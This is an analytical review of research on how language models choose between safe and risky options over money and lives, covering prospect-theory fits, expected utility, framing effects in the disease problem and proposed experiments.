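The best-known choice between a safe and a risky rescue is the disease problem, which Tversky and Kahneman published in 1981. They asked one group of students to imagine that a disease was about to kill 600 people. One programme would save 200 of them, and the other would have a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Both would save 200 people on average, but 72% of the students chose the sure programme.

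A second group read about the same programmes, but with the results given as deaths. Under one, 400 people would die. Under the other, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. This time 78% chose the gamble.

Prospect theory explains the reversal by assuming that people apply a flattening curve to the gains or losses described in the question. For example, a judge might score each outcome by the square root of the number of lives, without distorting the probabilities. If the judge counts people saved, the sure programme scores 14.1 and the gamble 8.2, so the judge chooses the sure programme. If the judge counts deaths, the sure programme scores a loss of 20 and the gamble a loss of 16.3, so the judge gambles.

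Choosing differently in the two versions is hard to defend. If the 200 survivors are a random selection, every patient has a one-third chance of living under either programme, so no patient has a reason to prefer one. Someone might still favour the sure programme because it rules out the loss of the whole community, but that reason applies in both versions. A better defence is that "200 people will be saved" leaves open what happens to the other 400. A reader who takes it to mean at least 200 has a good reason to choose the sure programme only in the first version.

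### Attitude to risk and sensitivity to wording

A single version of the disease problem can't show whether a judge is risk averse, because the judge may be responding to the wording. The table shows how often four judges would choose the sure programme. The first row is Tversky and Kahneman's result, and the others are invented.

| Judge | Told how many live | Told how many die | Average | Difference |
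|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tversky and Kahneman's students | 72% | 22% | 47% | 50 points |
| Avoids risk, ignores wording | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| Follows the wording | 90% | 10% | 50% | 80 points |
| Indifferent to risk and wording | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |

The average measures the attitude to risk, and by that measure the students were close to neutral. The difference measures the effect of the wording. A researcher who asked only the first question would conclude that the judges in the second and third rows were equally cautious, though the judge in the third row takes the gamble 90% of the time when the question mentions deaths.

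The difference between wordings is less reliable for a model that nearly always gives the same answer. Under the softmax choice rule, a change of wording that moves an undecided model from 50% to 73% would move one at 99% only to 99.6%. A model with a strong preference can therefore seem unaffected by wording. If the sure programme saved fewer people, such as 150 or 100, the model would be closer to indifference and any effect of the wording would be visible.

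### How models handle the disease problem

*Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) tested whether models act on the principles they profess, and included a smaller version of the disease problem. In it, a doctor chooses between a treatment that saves 100 people and one with a one-third chance of saving 300. A second version gives the first treatment's result as 200 deaths. The researchers asked each model a general question, such as whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, in 11 wordings. They then gave it specific scenarios to see whether it followed the same principle. They tested GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which their developers have since replaced.

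The main measure is the gap between how often a model endorses a principle in general and how often it follows that principle in the scenarios. For questions about risk, the average gap was 0.47 for GPT-4.1 and 0.26 for Gemini. On one of the six general questions about risk, GPT-4.1's gap was 1, so it always endorsed one principle and always acted on the opposite one.

These figures cover 39 scenarios about risk, including choices about money, so they don't show how either model answered the disease problem. The measure also can't separate the effect of risk from the effect of wording. If a model always says it prefers safe options, but chooses the sure treatment whenever the question mentions people saved and the gamble whenever it mentions deaths, its gap is 0.5. A model that tossed a coin in every scenario would have the same gap.

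Claude's results show another drawback of starting from a general principle. Gu and colleagues left Claude out of the comparison because it gave neutral answers to 84% of the general questions on average, although it did choose in the specific scenarios. Measuring the effect of wording requires only the two versions of a scenario, so Claude's answers to the disease problem could still have been informative.

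The printed versions need changes before anyone uses them to measure attitudes to risk. They omit the number of people who have the disease, so readers must infer from the gamble that the total is 300. The sure treatment is option A both times, so a model that always answers "A" would look risk averse and unaffected by wording. A clearer prompt would specify that 100 people live and 200 die, and would swap the order of the options. The original problem and explanations of the mistake people make also probably appear many times in models' training data, so changing 600 to 300 may not stop a model from recognising it.

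### Whether a gamble is worth the average of its outcomes

A more general test is whether a model values a gamble at the average value of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, which economists call the expected utility property. Mazeika and colleagues estimated a utility for each gamble from the model's forced choices, treating the gamble like any other outcome, and compared it with the weighted average. Some gambles stated their odds, such as a 50% chance of $100 and otherwise nothing. Others left the model to judge the odds. For example, the news that a Democrat will win the 2028 presidential election could refer to any of several candidates.

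Models that scored higher on a broad test of knowledge had smaller average errors. For gambles without stated odds, the correlation between a model's score and its error was about –0.68. This suggests that the larger models combine probabilities and values fairly consistently, even when they can reply with only one letter and have no room to calculate.

A model can have a small average error even if it handles probability poorly. If one outcome has a utility of 1.0 and the other 1.2, their weighted average must lie between the two, so a model that ignored the odds could be wrong by at most 0.2. A gamble between saving one person and saving a thousand would be a harder test if the model gives those outcomes very different utilities. The paper doesn't report how many of its gambles concerned lives. Its example with stated odds is about money, and none of the 20 sample outcomes it lists gives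 a number of lives.

If the expected utility property held for lives, gambles would provide a second way to measure the shape of the fitted value curves. If the two methods agreed, it would be much less plausible that the curves bend because noise grows with the number of people.

### Ten lives for certain or an even chance of one or a hundred

Mazeika and colleagues' two claims, that value rises with the logarithm of the number of lives and that models roughly follow expected utility, together make a precise prediction. On their curve, saving 10 people for certain has this utility:

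U(10) = a ln(10) + b

An even chance of saving either 1 person or 100 has the average of two utilities:

½U(1) + ½U(100) = ½b + ½(a ln(100) + b) = a ln(10) + b

The two are equal because ln(100) is twice ln(10). A model that fits both claims should therefore be indifferent, though the gamble saves 50.5 people on average. The prediction doesn't depend on a or b, so it is the same for a model that nearly always saves ten people over one and for a model that barely distinguishes them.

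Other curves give different predictions. The table shows how many people a sure option would have to save to be as good as a gamble that saves 100 people if it succeeds and one if it fails.

| Value curve | 10% chance of success | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 10.9 | 50.5 | 90.1 |
| Square root | 3.6 | 30 | 83 |
| Power function, α = 0.1 | 1.8 | 13 | 69 |
| Logarithm | 1.6 | 10 | 63 |

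A researcher could find a model's position in this table by raising the number of certain rescues until the model prefers them to the gamble. The most useful single question offers a choice between saving 25 people for certain and an even chance of saving 1 or 100. The logarithmic judge, if noisy enough to save five people over one in only 90% of its answers, takes the 25 in 78% of them. A straight-line judge prefers the gamble. Noise that is equally likely to favour either option can bring the share of answers in which that judge takes the 25 close to 50%, but not above it.

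Distorted probabilities don't invalidate the test either. A judge who counts every life equally would find 10 certain rescues as good as the gamble only if they treated an even chance as a 9% chance. The 42% weight from Tversky and Kahneman's money experiments would lower that judge's balance point only from 50.5 to about 43, and the logarithmic judge's from 10 to 7.

If a model does choose the 25, its weak response to numbers is not just an artefact of the fitting, and following its advice could lose many lives. On a logarithmic curve, an even chance of saving 1 person or 10,000 is only as good as saving 100 for certain. A model with that curve would recommend a clinic certain to save 101 people over a vaccine trial with those odds, even though the trial would save about 4,900 more people on average. If the model prefers the gamble, at least one of the two claims fails for lives, though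 the researcher can't tell which from this question alone. The researcher should also ask with and without reasoning, because a model that writes out the calculation will find that the gamble saves 50.5 people on average and may choose it for that reason.

The worse outcome has to save at least one person because a logarithm gives saving nobody a value of minus infinity. A judge who followed the formula literally would refuse a 99.9% chance of saving a million people if the alternative was saving one person for certain. Changing the formula to ln(1 + N) removes this problem and allows a prediction for Tversky and Kahneman's version of the disease problem. Counting people saved, the judge would rather save 8 of the 600 for certain than take the one-third chance of saving them all. Counting deaths on the same curve, the judge would take the gamble rather than accept 71 certain deaths, even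 though accepting them would save 529 people. With a curve this flat, the wording affects the choice far more than the number of people a programme saves.

### Putting bystanders at risk

In sacrificial dilemmas, the benefit to some people, the harm to others, or both can be uncertain. In *Ratio and Probability in Moral Judgment*, Ryazanov, Wang and colleagues (2019) varied the numbers of lives and the probabilities over six studies and concluded that people are "non-consequentialists who are sensitive to expected value". This is more consistent with counting killing as an extra harm and weighing it against the benefits than with prohibiting it absolutely.

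*Sensitivity to shifts in probability of harm and benefit in moral dilemmas* (Ryazanov, Wang and colleagues, 2021), a later paper by most of the same researchers, shows how expected value can fail to describe people's moral judgments. In the study, 1,019 people each read one of eight cases. In four cases, a man called Harry can save two people for certain by raising the risk of death for each of four bystanders by 25 percentage points. In the other four, he can kill one bystander to lower the risk of death for each of eight people by 25 points. In every case, acting saves two lives and causes one death on average. Participants rated whether Harry should act, from –5 (very confident he should not) to 5 (very confident he should).

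| Risk changes between | Raised for four bystanders | Lowered for eight people | Change in weight (Tversky and Kahneman) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% and 25% | 1.55 | 0.35 | 29 points |
| 25% and 50% | 1.19 | 0.33 | 13 points |
| 50% and 75% | 0.89 | 0.76 | 15 points |
| 75% and 100% | –0.55 | 0.81 | 43 points |

Support for endangering the bystanders fell as their final risk rose, and became opposition when they were certain to die. The small differences between the first three ratings could each be due to chance, but the last drop is about four times its standard error. The starting point for the people Harry could save made no reliable difference.

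The last column shows how much each change in risk would count under Tversky and Kahneman's weighting function for monetary gains. People objected less to raising the bystanders' risk from 0% to 25% than from 25% to 50%, although the function gives the first change about twice as much weight, so such a function doesn't explain the ratings. A model that copied human attitudes to money gambles would therefore not necessarily copy human judgments about risking lives. Ryazanov and colleagues also tested equivalent gains and losses of money, and found that the starting point made no difference for those.

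People may object to the last step because it takes away the bystanders' only chance of surviving. This reason is coherent, although the plan causes one extra death on average in every case. The participants apparently didn't see their objection as just a mistake, because the effect grew when they could compare the cases directly. Comparing options directly led Hsee's students to correct their ice cream prices, but it doesn't always move people closer to expected value.

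### Risk limits and hidden doubts

Someone who rejects adding up lives could instead limit the risk that an act may impose. Wei (2026) argues in *Measure of Morality* that fixed limits lead to absurd results. Suppose a rule forbids leaving a bystander with more than a 20% risk of death. It permits an act that raises five people's chance of survival from 10% to 20% while raising one bystander's risk from 0% to 19%. But it forbids an act that raises the five people's chance from 1% to 99% while raising the bystander's risk from 19.9% to 20.01%. On average, the first act saves 0.5 lives and causes 0.19 deaths, while the second saves 4.9 lives and causes about 0.001 deaths.

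A rule that limits the increase in risk, rather than the final level, would avoid this example because it would allow the tiny increase. But a series of tiny increases could then raise a person's risk to any level. The 2021 ratings suggest that ordinary judgments depend partly on the final level, so Wei's objection applies to them as well as to the invented rule.

Probability may also affect answers to dilemmas that don't mention it. Participants in *Impact of uncertainty and ambiguous outcome phrasing on moral decision-making* read that outcomes "will" happen, but mostly gave them less than a 100% chance. They were less sure that killing one person would save the other five when they would harm the victim directly, and their estimates correlated with their choices.

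Refusing to push the stranger off the footbridge might therefore reflect doubt that his body would stop the trolley. But someone who only counts lives would have to put the chance of saving the five below 20% to refuse. The correlation could also arise because people who don't want to push look for reasons to think it wouldn't work. A researcher studying a model could ask for its probability estimates in one chat and its choice in another, so that neither answer influences the other.

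### Risky sacrifices for models

Gu and colleagues' scenarios include a driverless car that will hit five pedestrians unless it swerves. In the printed example, GPT-4.1 chose to swerve when this meant hitting one other person, but not when it meant hitting two. Its stated reason was that swerving would harm people not otherwise at risk. Gu and colleagues interpret the change as a shift from utilitarian to deontological reasoning.

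That explanation applies equally to one victim and two, so it can't account for the change. Someone applying a single principle could also give both answers. If killing one person counts as much as failing to save three, hitting one person counts as 3 against the 5 saved, and hitting two counts as 6. Any weight between 2.5 and 5 gives the same result. Refusing to hit two people to save five is also hard to reconcile with the lever experiments, where all the models Ding and colleagues tested chose to kill four people to save five, so the setting or the wording probably matters too.

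Another version gives the car a 50% chance of hitting the two people if it swerves. The expected number of people hit is one, as in the case where GPT-4.1 was willing to swerve. The model should swerve again if it multiplies the number of people by the probability, but refuse if it treats a 50% chance of hitting two people as seriously as a certainty. The results don't show which it did, because they combine this answer with answers to other moral scenarios. This version also specifies that the five pedestrians will be hit "with 100% certainty", which could make swerving more attractive even if the model ignored the 50%.

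A longer series of questions would show much more about how a model combines the two quantities. In every question, the car would save five people by swerving, and the expected number of people it killed would be one: one person for certain, two with a 50% chance, four with a 25% chance, ten with a 10% chance or a hundred with a 1% chance. A judge who counts expected deaths would find all five cases equally acceptable. If each additional death matters less to the judge than the one before, swerving becomes more acceptable down the list. If each matters more, because the judge dreads catastrophes, swerving becomes less acceptable. A judge who rejects any chance of killing above 20% would refuse the first three cases and accept the last two.

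Overweighting small probabilities would also make the later cases less acceptable, which could look like a dread of catastrophes. To check for this, the researcher could keep the number of people at ten and vary only the chance of hitting them, which leaves the value of the outcome unchanged.

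## Prospect-theory curves fitted to models' gambles

Most published curves for language models' risky choices come from gambles about money. If a model treats numbers of lives the way it treats amounts of money, these curves could predict how it would choose between a safe rescue and a risky one. But estimates from the money studies often conflict, sometimes for the same model, so they need checking before anyone applies them to lives.

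The usual human benchmark is Tversky and Kahneman's, with a value exponent of 0.88 and losses weighed 2.25 times as heavily as gains. A person with that curve would accept an even chance of winning some amount or losing $10 only if the win were at least $25, assuming both outcomes get equal weight. Other samples give different figures. Marks and Vollberg cite a recent meta-analysis that puts the loss multiplier at 1.96. Jia and colleagues compare models with a human sample whose exponent is 0.52 and whose loss multiplier is 3.47, and Wang and colleagues use a study of households in Vietnam, with figures of 0.67 and 2.63. A model with an exponent of 0.6 is therefore more risk averse than people by Tversky and Kahneman's benchmark and less by Jia and colleagues'.

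### The published estimates

Jia et al. and Wang et al. both used three lists of lotteries that economists had designed for the Vietnamese study. In the first list, option A always pays $20 with a 30% chance and $5 otherwise. Option B has a 10% chance of paying a prize that rises from $34 in row 1 to $850 in row 14, and pays $2 otherwise. Jia et al. asked each model for the last row in which it would take A, and repeated this 300 times. Wang et al. roughly doubled the sums and asked about each row separately, 256 times. They told GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash not to calculate expected values, and the other models not to reason.

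The two papers use different weighting formulas, so the table converts their parameters into two comparable quantities, the weight given to a 10% chance and the sure sum equivalent to a 50% chance of $100. Jia and colleagues tested the first three models, and Wang and colleagues tested the other five.

| Who chooses | Value exponent | Loss multiplier | A 10% chance counts as | An even chance of $100 is worth |
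|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Tversky and Kahneman) | 0.88 | 2.25 | 19% | $37 |
| People (Vietnam) | 0.67 | 2.63 | 17% | $31 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.40 | 1.48 | 7% | $20 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.69 | 6.32 | 15% | $33 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 0.50 | 2.33 | 13% | $24 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.53 | 0.57 | 19% | $18 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.43 | 0.01 | 0.03% | $1 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.60 | 1.21 | 13% | $31 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.45 | 4.00 | 0.1% | $3 |
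| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.50 | 1.50 | 14% | $23 |

Wang and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B, but prospect theory fit their choices too poorly to meet the paper's own standard. Some of the models that passed have implausible curves. GPT-5 Mini's curve implies that it would swap an even chance of $100 for $3, which is hard to believe. Its loss multiplier of 4.00 looks like the highest value the fitting software allowed, since Qwen2.5 7B's estimates in the paper's later tests stop at exactly 4.00. Because Wang and colleagues fixed the sensitivity of the choice rule in advance, their exponents also partly reflect noise in the answers.

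Jia and colleagues allowed exponents above 1, which would mean a taste for risk, to avoid assuming the human curve in advance. All three models still came out risk averse, and they treat this as a finding about the models. The answer format may have contributed. In the second list, a model that maximises expected money is indifferent in row 1 and prefers B from row 2, so it should answer 1. The prompt permits no lower answer, so a model that would take the riskier option in every row must also answer 1.

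A model that ignored the lotteries could still produce a human-looking curve. If it named row 7, the middle of the permitted range, in both of the first two lists, its answers would fit an exponent of 0.64 and a 17% weight on a 10% chance, both close to the Vietnamese figures. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus have other combinations of exponent and weight, so they evidently did not answer this way, but a human-looking curve from these lists is weak evidence of human-like judgment.

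The lists also measure loss aversion very coarsely. With Claude 3 Opus's exponent, naming row 6 of the third list fits any loss multiplier between 4.8 and 13.5. The midpoint, 9.2, is the largest value in the paper's results for that model. Claude's average of 6.32 therefore comes from a few widely spaced values, so the claim that Claude is about twice as loss averse as people depends heavily on where those midpoints fall.

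### Models close to expected value

The best evidence that some models nearly maximise expected money comes from Marks and Vollberg, who had nine instruction-tuned models choose between a sure sum and an even-chance gamble. Five of them (Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3, Gemini 3 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 nano) gambled in 94% to 99.9% of cases when the gamble's expected value was higher than the sure sum, and in at most 10% when it was lower. Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed expected value less closely, gambling in 84% and 11% of these cases, as did Llama 3.1 70B, at 73% and 21%. GPT-4o mini gambled more than half the time even when the gamble's expected value was lower. Llama 4 Maverick rarely gambled, and no formula described its choices well.

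Most of the models also took the sure sum when the two options had equal expected value, gambling in 11% to 38% of those cases. This caution is one reason prospect theory fitted eight of the nine models better than expected value did. Their loss multipliers ranged from 0.88 to 1.59, all below both human benchmarks. Wang and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Yee and Koh that also found weaker loss aversion in models than in people.

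Earlier results near expected value are harder to trust. In 2024, Ross and colleagues gave nine models 56 gambles, each with seven sure sums to accept or reject. Their example prompt states the gamble's expected value, so a model could choose by comparing that number with the sure sum. Only GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo met the study's consistency requirement, under which a model that accepts $60 instead of a gamble shouldn't reject $70. Both were less risk averse than people about gains and showed no distortion of the probabilities of gains, although the paper's introduction describes their risk aversion as similar to people's.

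Liu, Yang and Tam (2025), in *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, gave two small open models a similar prompt that also included the expected value. The curve fitted to OLMo 2 7B had exponents of about 1.0 and a loss multiplier of about 1.03, which almost exactly matches expected value. The curve for Llama 3 8B had an exponent of about 1.22 for gains and 1.12 for losses, with a loss multiplier of about 0.5, and Liu and colleagues conclude that this model is more willing to take risks.

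Llama's numbers may be an artefact of the fitting. The printed formulas set a sure sum in dollars equal to the value of the gamble, without converting that value back into dollars. If the software did the same, the loss multiplier would have to cancel out the exponent. With Llama's figures for male personas it nearly does, since a loss of $300 has a value of about 308. Leaving out the conversion would also push exponents towards 1. For example, someone who values money by its square root finds $25 as good as an even chance of $100, but the fit would give them an exponent of 0.85 instead of 0.5.

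### Models that distort probabilities

Marks and Vollberg used only even chances, so their results can't show how the newer models treat rare events. In the older results, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.0 Pro overweighted small probabilities, as people do, while GPT-4 Turbo underweighted them. Ross and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo distorted probabilities of losses more strongly than people do, overweighting the small ones. Among the models Wang and colleagues tested, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen2.5 32B overweighted a 10% chance slightly, whereas GPT-5 Mini and Qwen2.5 7B gave it almost no weight, according to the fitted curves.

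These differences could change decisions if they applied to lives. For example, a railway might have to choose between a barrier certain to prevent one death and signalling with a 2% chance of preventing 100. Under Claude 3 Opus's weighting function, a 2% chance counts as about 6%, so a judge who valued every life equally would treat the signalling as worth about six certain lives. Under GPT-4 Turbo's, it counts as about 0.7%, so the same judge would build the barrier.

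### The same model with a different prompt

Two of the 2024 studies got very different results for GPT-4 Turbo. Jia and colleagues gave it an exponent of 0.40, the lowest of any model they tested. Ross and colleagues found it less risk averse about gains than Tversky and Kahneman's participants, which implies an exponent above 0.88. In Jia's study the model had to name a row without explanation, while in Ross's it accepted or rejected sums beside a printed expected value.

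Personas change the curves about as much. Jia and colleagues asked the models to consider the risk preferences of an invented person with a randomly assigned age, sex, education, marital status and home area. On average, a 50% chance of $100 was worth $37 on GPT-4 Turbo's curve, up from $20, and $8 on Gemini 1.0 Pro's, down from $24. Claude 3 Opus's loss multiplier fell from 6.3 to 2.6. With personas, the models may have been predicting what someone else would choose.

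A model's description of a person's attitude to risk may not match how it gambles when it plays that person. Liu and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B to classify 400 invented investors, and it called 94.5% of the women and 24.5% of the men risk averse. But when it gambled as the same characters, the average exponent for gains was 1.22 for both sexes. Similarly, in Ross and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4's curve hardly moved when they told it to be risk averse, though it did shift when they showed it one example of a cautious choice.

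Wang and colleagues replaced percentages with words such as "likely". They first measured the probability each model attached to each phrase by having it choose between a stated chance of $100 and, for example, a "probable" win of $100. People put "possible" at about 60%, but GPT-5 Mini treated it like a 4% chance. Llama 3.1 8B hardly distinguished "likely" (42%) from "highly unlikely" (33%).

The researchers then replaced the percentages in the lotteries for five open models with phrases meant to match them. The exponents mostly stayed similar for the larger models, but the loss multipliers and weights changed. Qwen2.5 32B's loss multiplier rose from 1.21 to 2.01 when the riskier option was in words, and Mistral 7B's ranged from 0.01 to 2.26 depending on which options the researchers reworded.

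Wang and colleagues interpret this as models changing their preferences when the same uncertainty is expressed differently, but some of the replacement phrases were poor matches. For Qwen2.5 32B, "somewhat likely" replaced a 10% chance, although the model had rated that phrase at 46%. The researchers rescaled the chances in each pair to add up to 100%, which still left this one at 32%. In Llama 3.1 8B's version, one option was "likely" to pay one sum and "almost certain" to pay the other, which is impossible. The fits accounted for the rescaled chances, but the verbal gambles still differed from the numerical ones and were sometimes incoherent, so the models' preferences may be more stable than the parameters suggest.

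Ratings depend even more on the format. Marks and Vollberg fitted exponents to how happy or unhappy each model said it would be about winning or losing between £0.20 and £12. When it rated each sum in a separate prompt, every model's exponent was 0.37 or lower. For the two models they tested in all three arrangements, GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5, these were the results:

| What the model could see | Exponent, gambling task | Exponent, stock-trading task |
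|---|---|---|
| One sum only | 0.16–0.20 | 0.26–0.43 |
| One sum and its own earlier answers | 0.34–0.56 | 0.52–0.68 |
| All the sums in one list | 0.87–0.98 | 0.98–0.99 |

GPT-5 nano's fitted curve values a £10 win at 1.4 times a £1 win when sums are shown one at a time, and at 9.5 times when they are shown in a list. Neither curve matches people on losses. With sums shown one at a time, eight of the nine models weighted wins more heavily than equal losses. Gemini 3 Flash rated wins of £6 to £12 at the top of the scale, but losses of the same size only about halfway down the negative side. A base model, Llama 3.1 405B, showed the same pattern, so instruction tuning is unlikely to be the only cause.

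Small wins already scored so high that the top of the scale may have caused some of the flattening. But that can't explain why the same model used the same scale almost proportionally when given a list. Choices always put two options side by side, which may be why the models that rated wins so highly showed little flattening when they gambled.

### Would the parameters apply to lives?

The strongest reason to expect some transfer from money to lives is that a model that multiplies 50% by £10 before choosing can multiply 50% by ten people just as easily. The instruction to pick the better option is also much the same. In prospect theory, the weight on a probability depends on the probability and not on the prize, so a weighting function fitted to money should apply to lives if the theory is right. Mazeika and colleagues also found that larger models come closer to expected utility across varied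 outcomes, although few of their examples concern lives.

There is less reason to expect the value exponent for money to carry over to lives, because being rescued doesn't lose its value the way extra money does. A model may also have learned the curve for money from economics textbooks and the curve for lives from news reports. Marks and Vollberg's largest sum was only 60 times the smallest, while a question about lives can go from one person to a million, and over that range a small error in the exponent makes a large difference. With an exponent of 0.88, a million people are worth about 190,000 times as much as one, and with 0.40, only about 250 times.

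The curves already fitted to lives also seem to bend more than those fitted to money. Under GPT-4 Turbo's money exponent of 0.40, going from 100 to 1,000 would add six times as much value as going from 1 to 10, and under Claude 3 Opus's 0.69, 24 times as much. The logarithmic curves that Mazeika and colleagues fitted to lives give the two steps equal value. The models and methods differ, and noise that grows with the number of people could account for part of the bend, but the difference is still evidence against using a money exponent for lives.

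Loss aversion is the hardest parameter to apply to lives. Marks and Vollberg point out that only gambles that could bring either a gain or a loss can measure it, because in a choice between two losses the loss-aversion multiplier applies to both options. For lives, such a gamble is a plan that might save some people and kill others. A model that rejects the plan may be following a rule against killing, so a multiplier fitted to its refusals would not separate loss aversion from that rule.

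Money gambles also usually ask what the model would choose for itself, whereas decisions about lives are made on behalf of other people. Ross and colleagues found that GPT-4's loss aversion differs between choosing and advising. It became less loss averse when it played a teenager, but when it gave advice, it recommended less loss aversion to senior citizens than to teenagers. Ryazanov and colleagues found that people also treat moral and monetary choices differently. Their moral judgments depended on how high a bystander's final risk was, in a way that their judgments about equivalent sums of money did not.

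A strong model's tendency to follow expected value probably carries over from money to lives when a question states every number and lets the model work through the calculation. Its fitted exponent, loss multiplier and weights probably don't carry over, since most of them change with the prompt even within questions about money.

### Testing money and lives together

None of the five money studies tested gambles over lives. Marks and Vollberg suggest testing domains beyond money next, and Wang and colleagues limit their conclusions to the lotteries they used. A direct test would give one model gambles with the same numbers in three versions: dollars for the model, dollars for a stranger, and lives saved. Comparing the two dollar versions would show how much the model's choices depend on who benefits, and comparing dollars for a stranger with lives saved would show the effect of replacing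 money with lives.

For each gamble, the researcher would raise a sure amount until the model switches to it, and take that amount as equal in value to the gamble. About 30 gambles would be enough if their probabilities ranged from 1% to 99% and some of them still paid a substantial amount or saved a substantial number of lives in the worse outcome. This design would separate a flattening value curve from distorted probability weights. The prompts shouldn't state expected values, and the researcher should run everything with and without reasoning. With eight questions per gamble, both orders of the options and ten repeats, each version needs 4,800 answers.

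The experiment would then test whether one set of parameters predicts the choices in all three versions nearly as well as separate sets do. The differences between versions could be large. A model with Tversky and Kahneman's parameters for both money and lives would value a certain $37 as much as a 50% chance of $100, and saving 37 people for certain as much as a 50% chance of saving 100. If it kept the same probability weights but valued lives by ln(1 + N), it would value saving six people for certain as much as that chance of saving 100. The experiment would be cheap, as Marks and Vollberg paid about $70 for access to the models in both of their studies.
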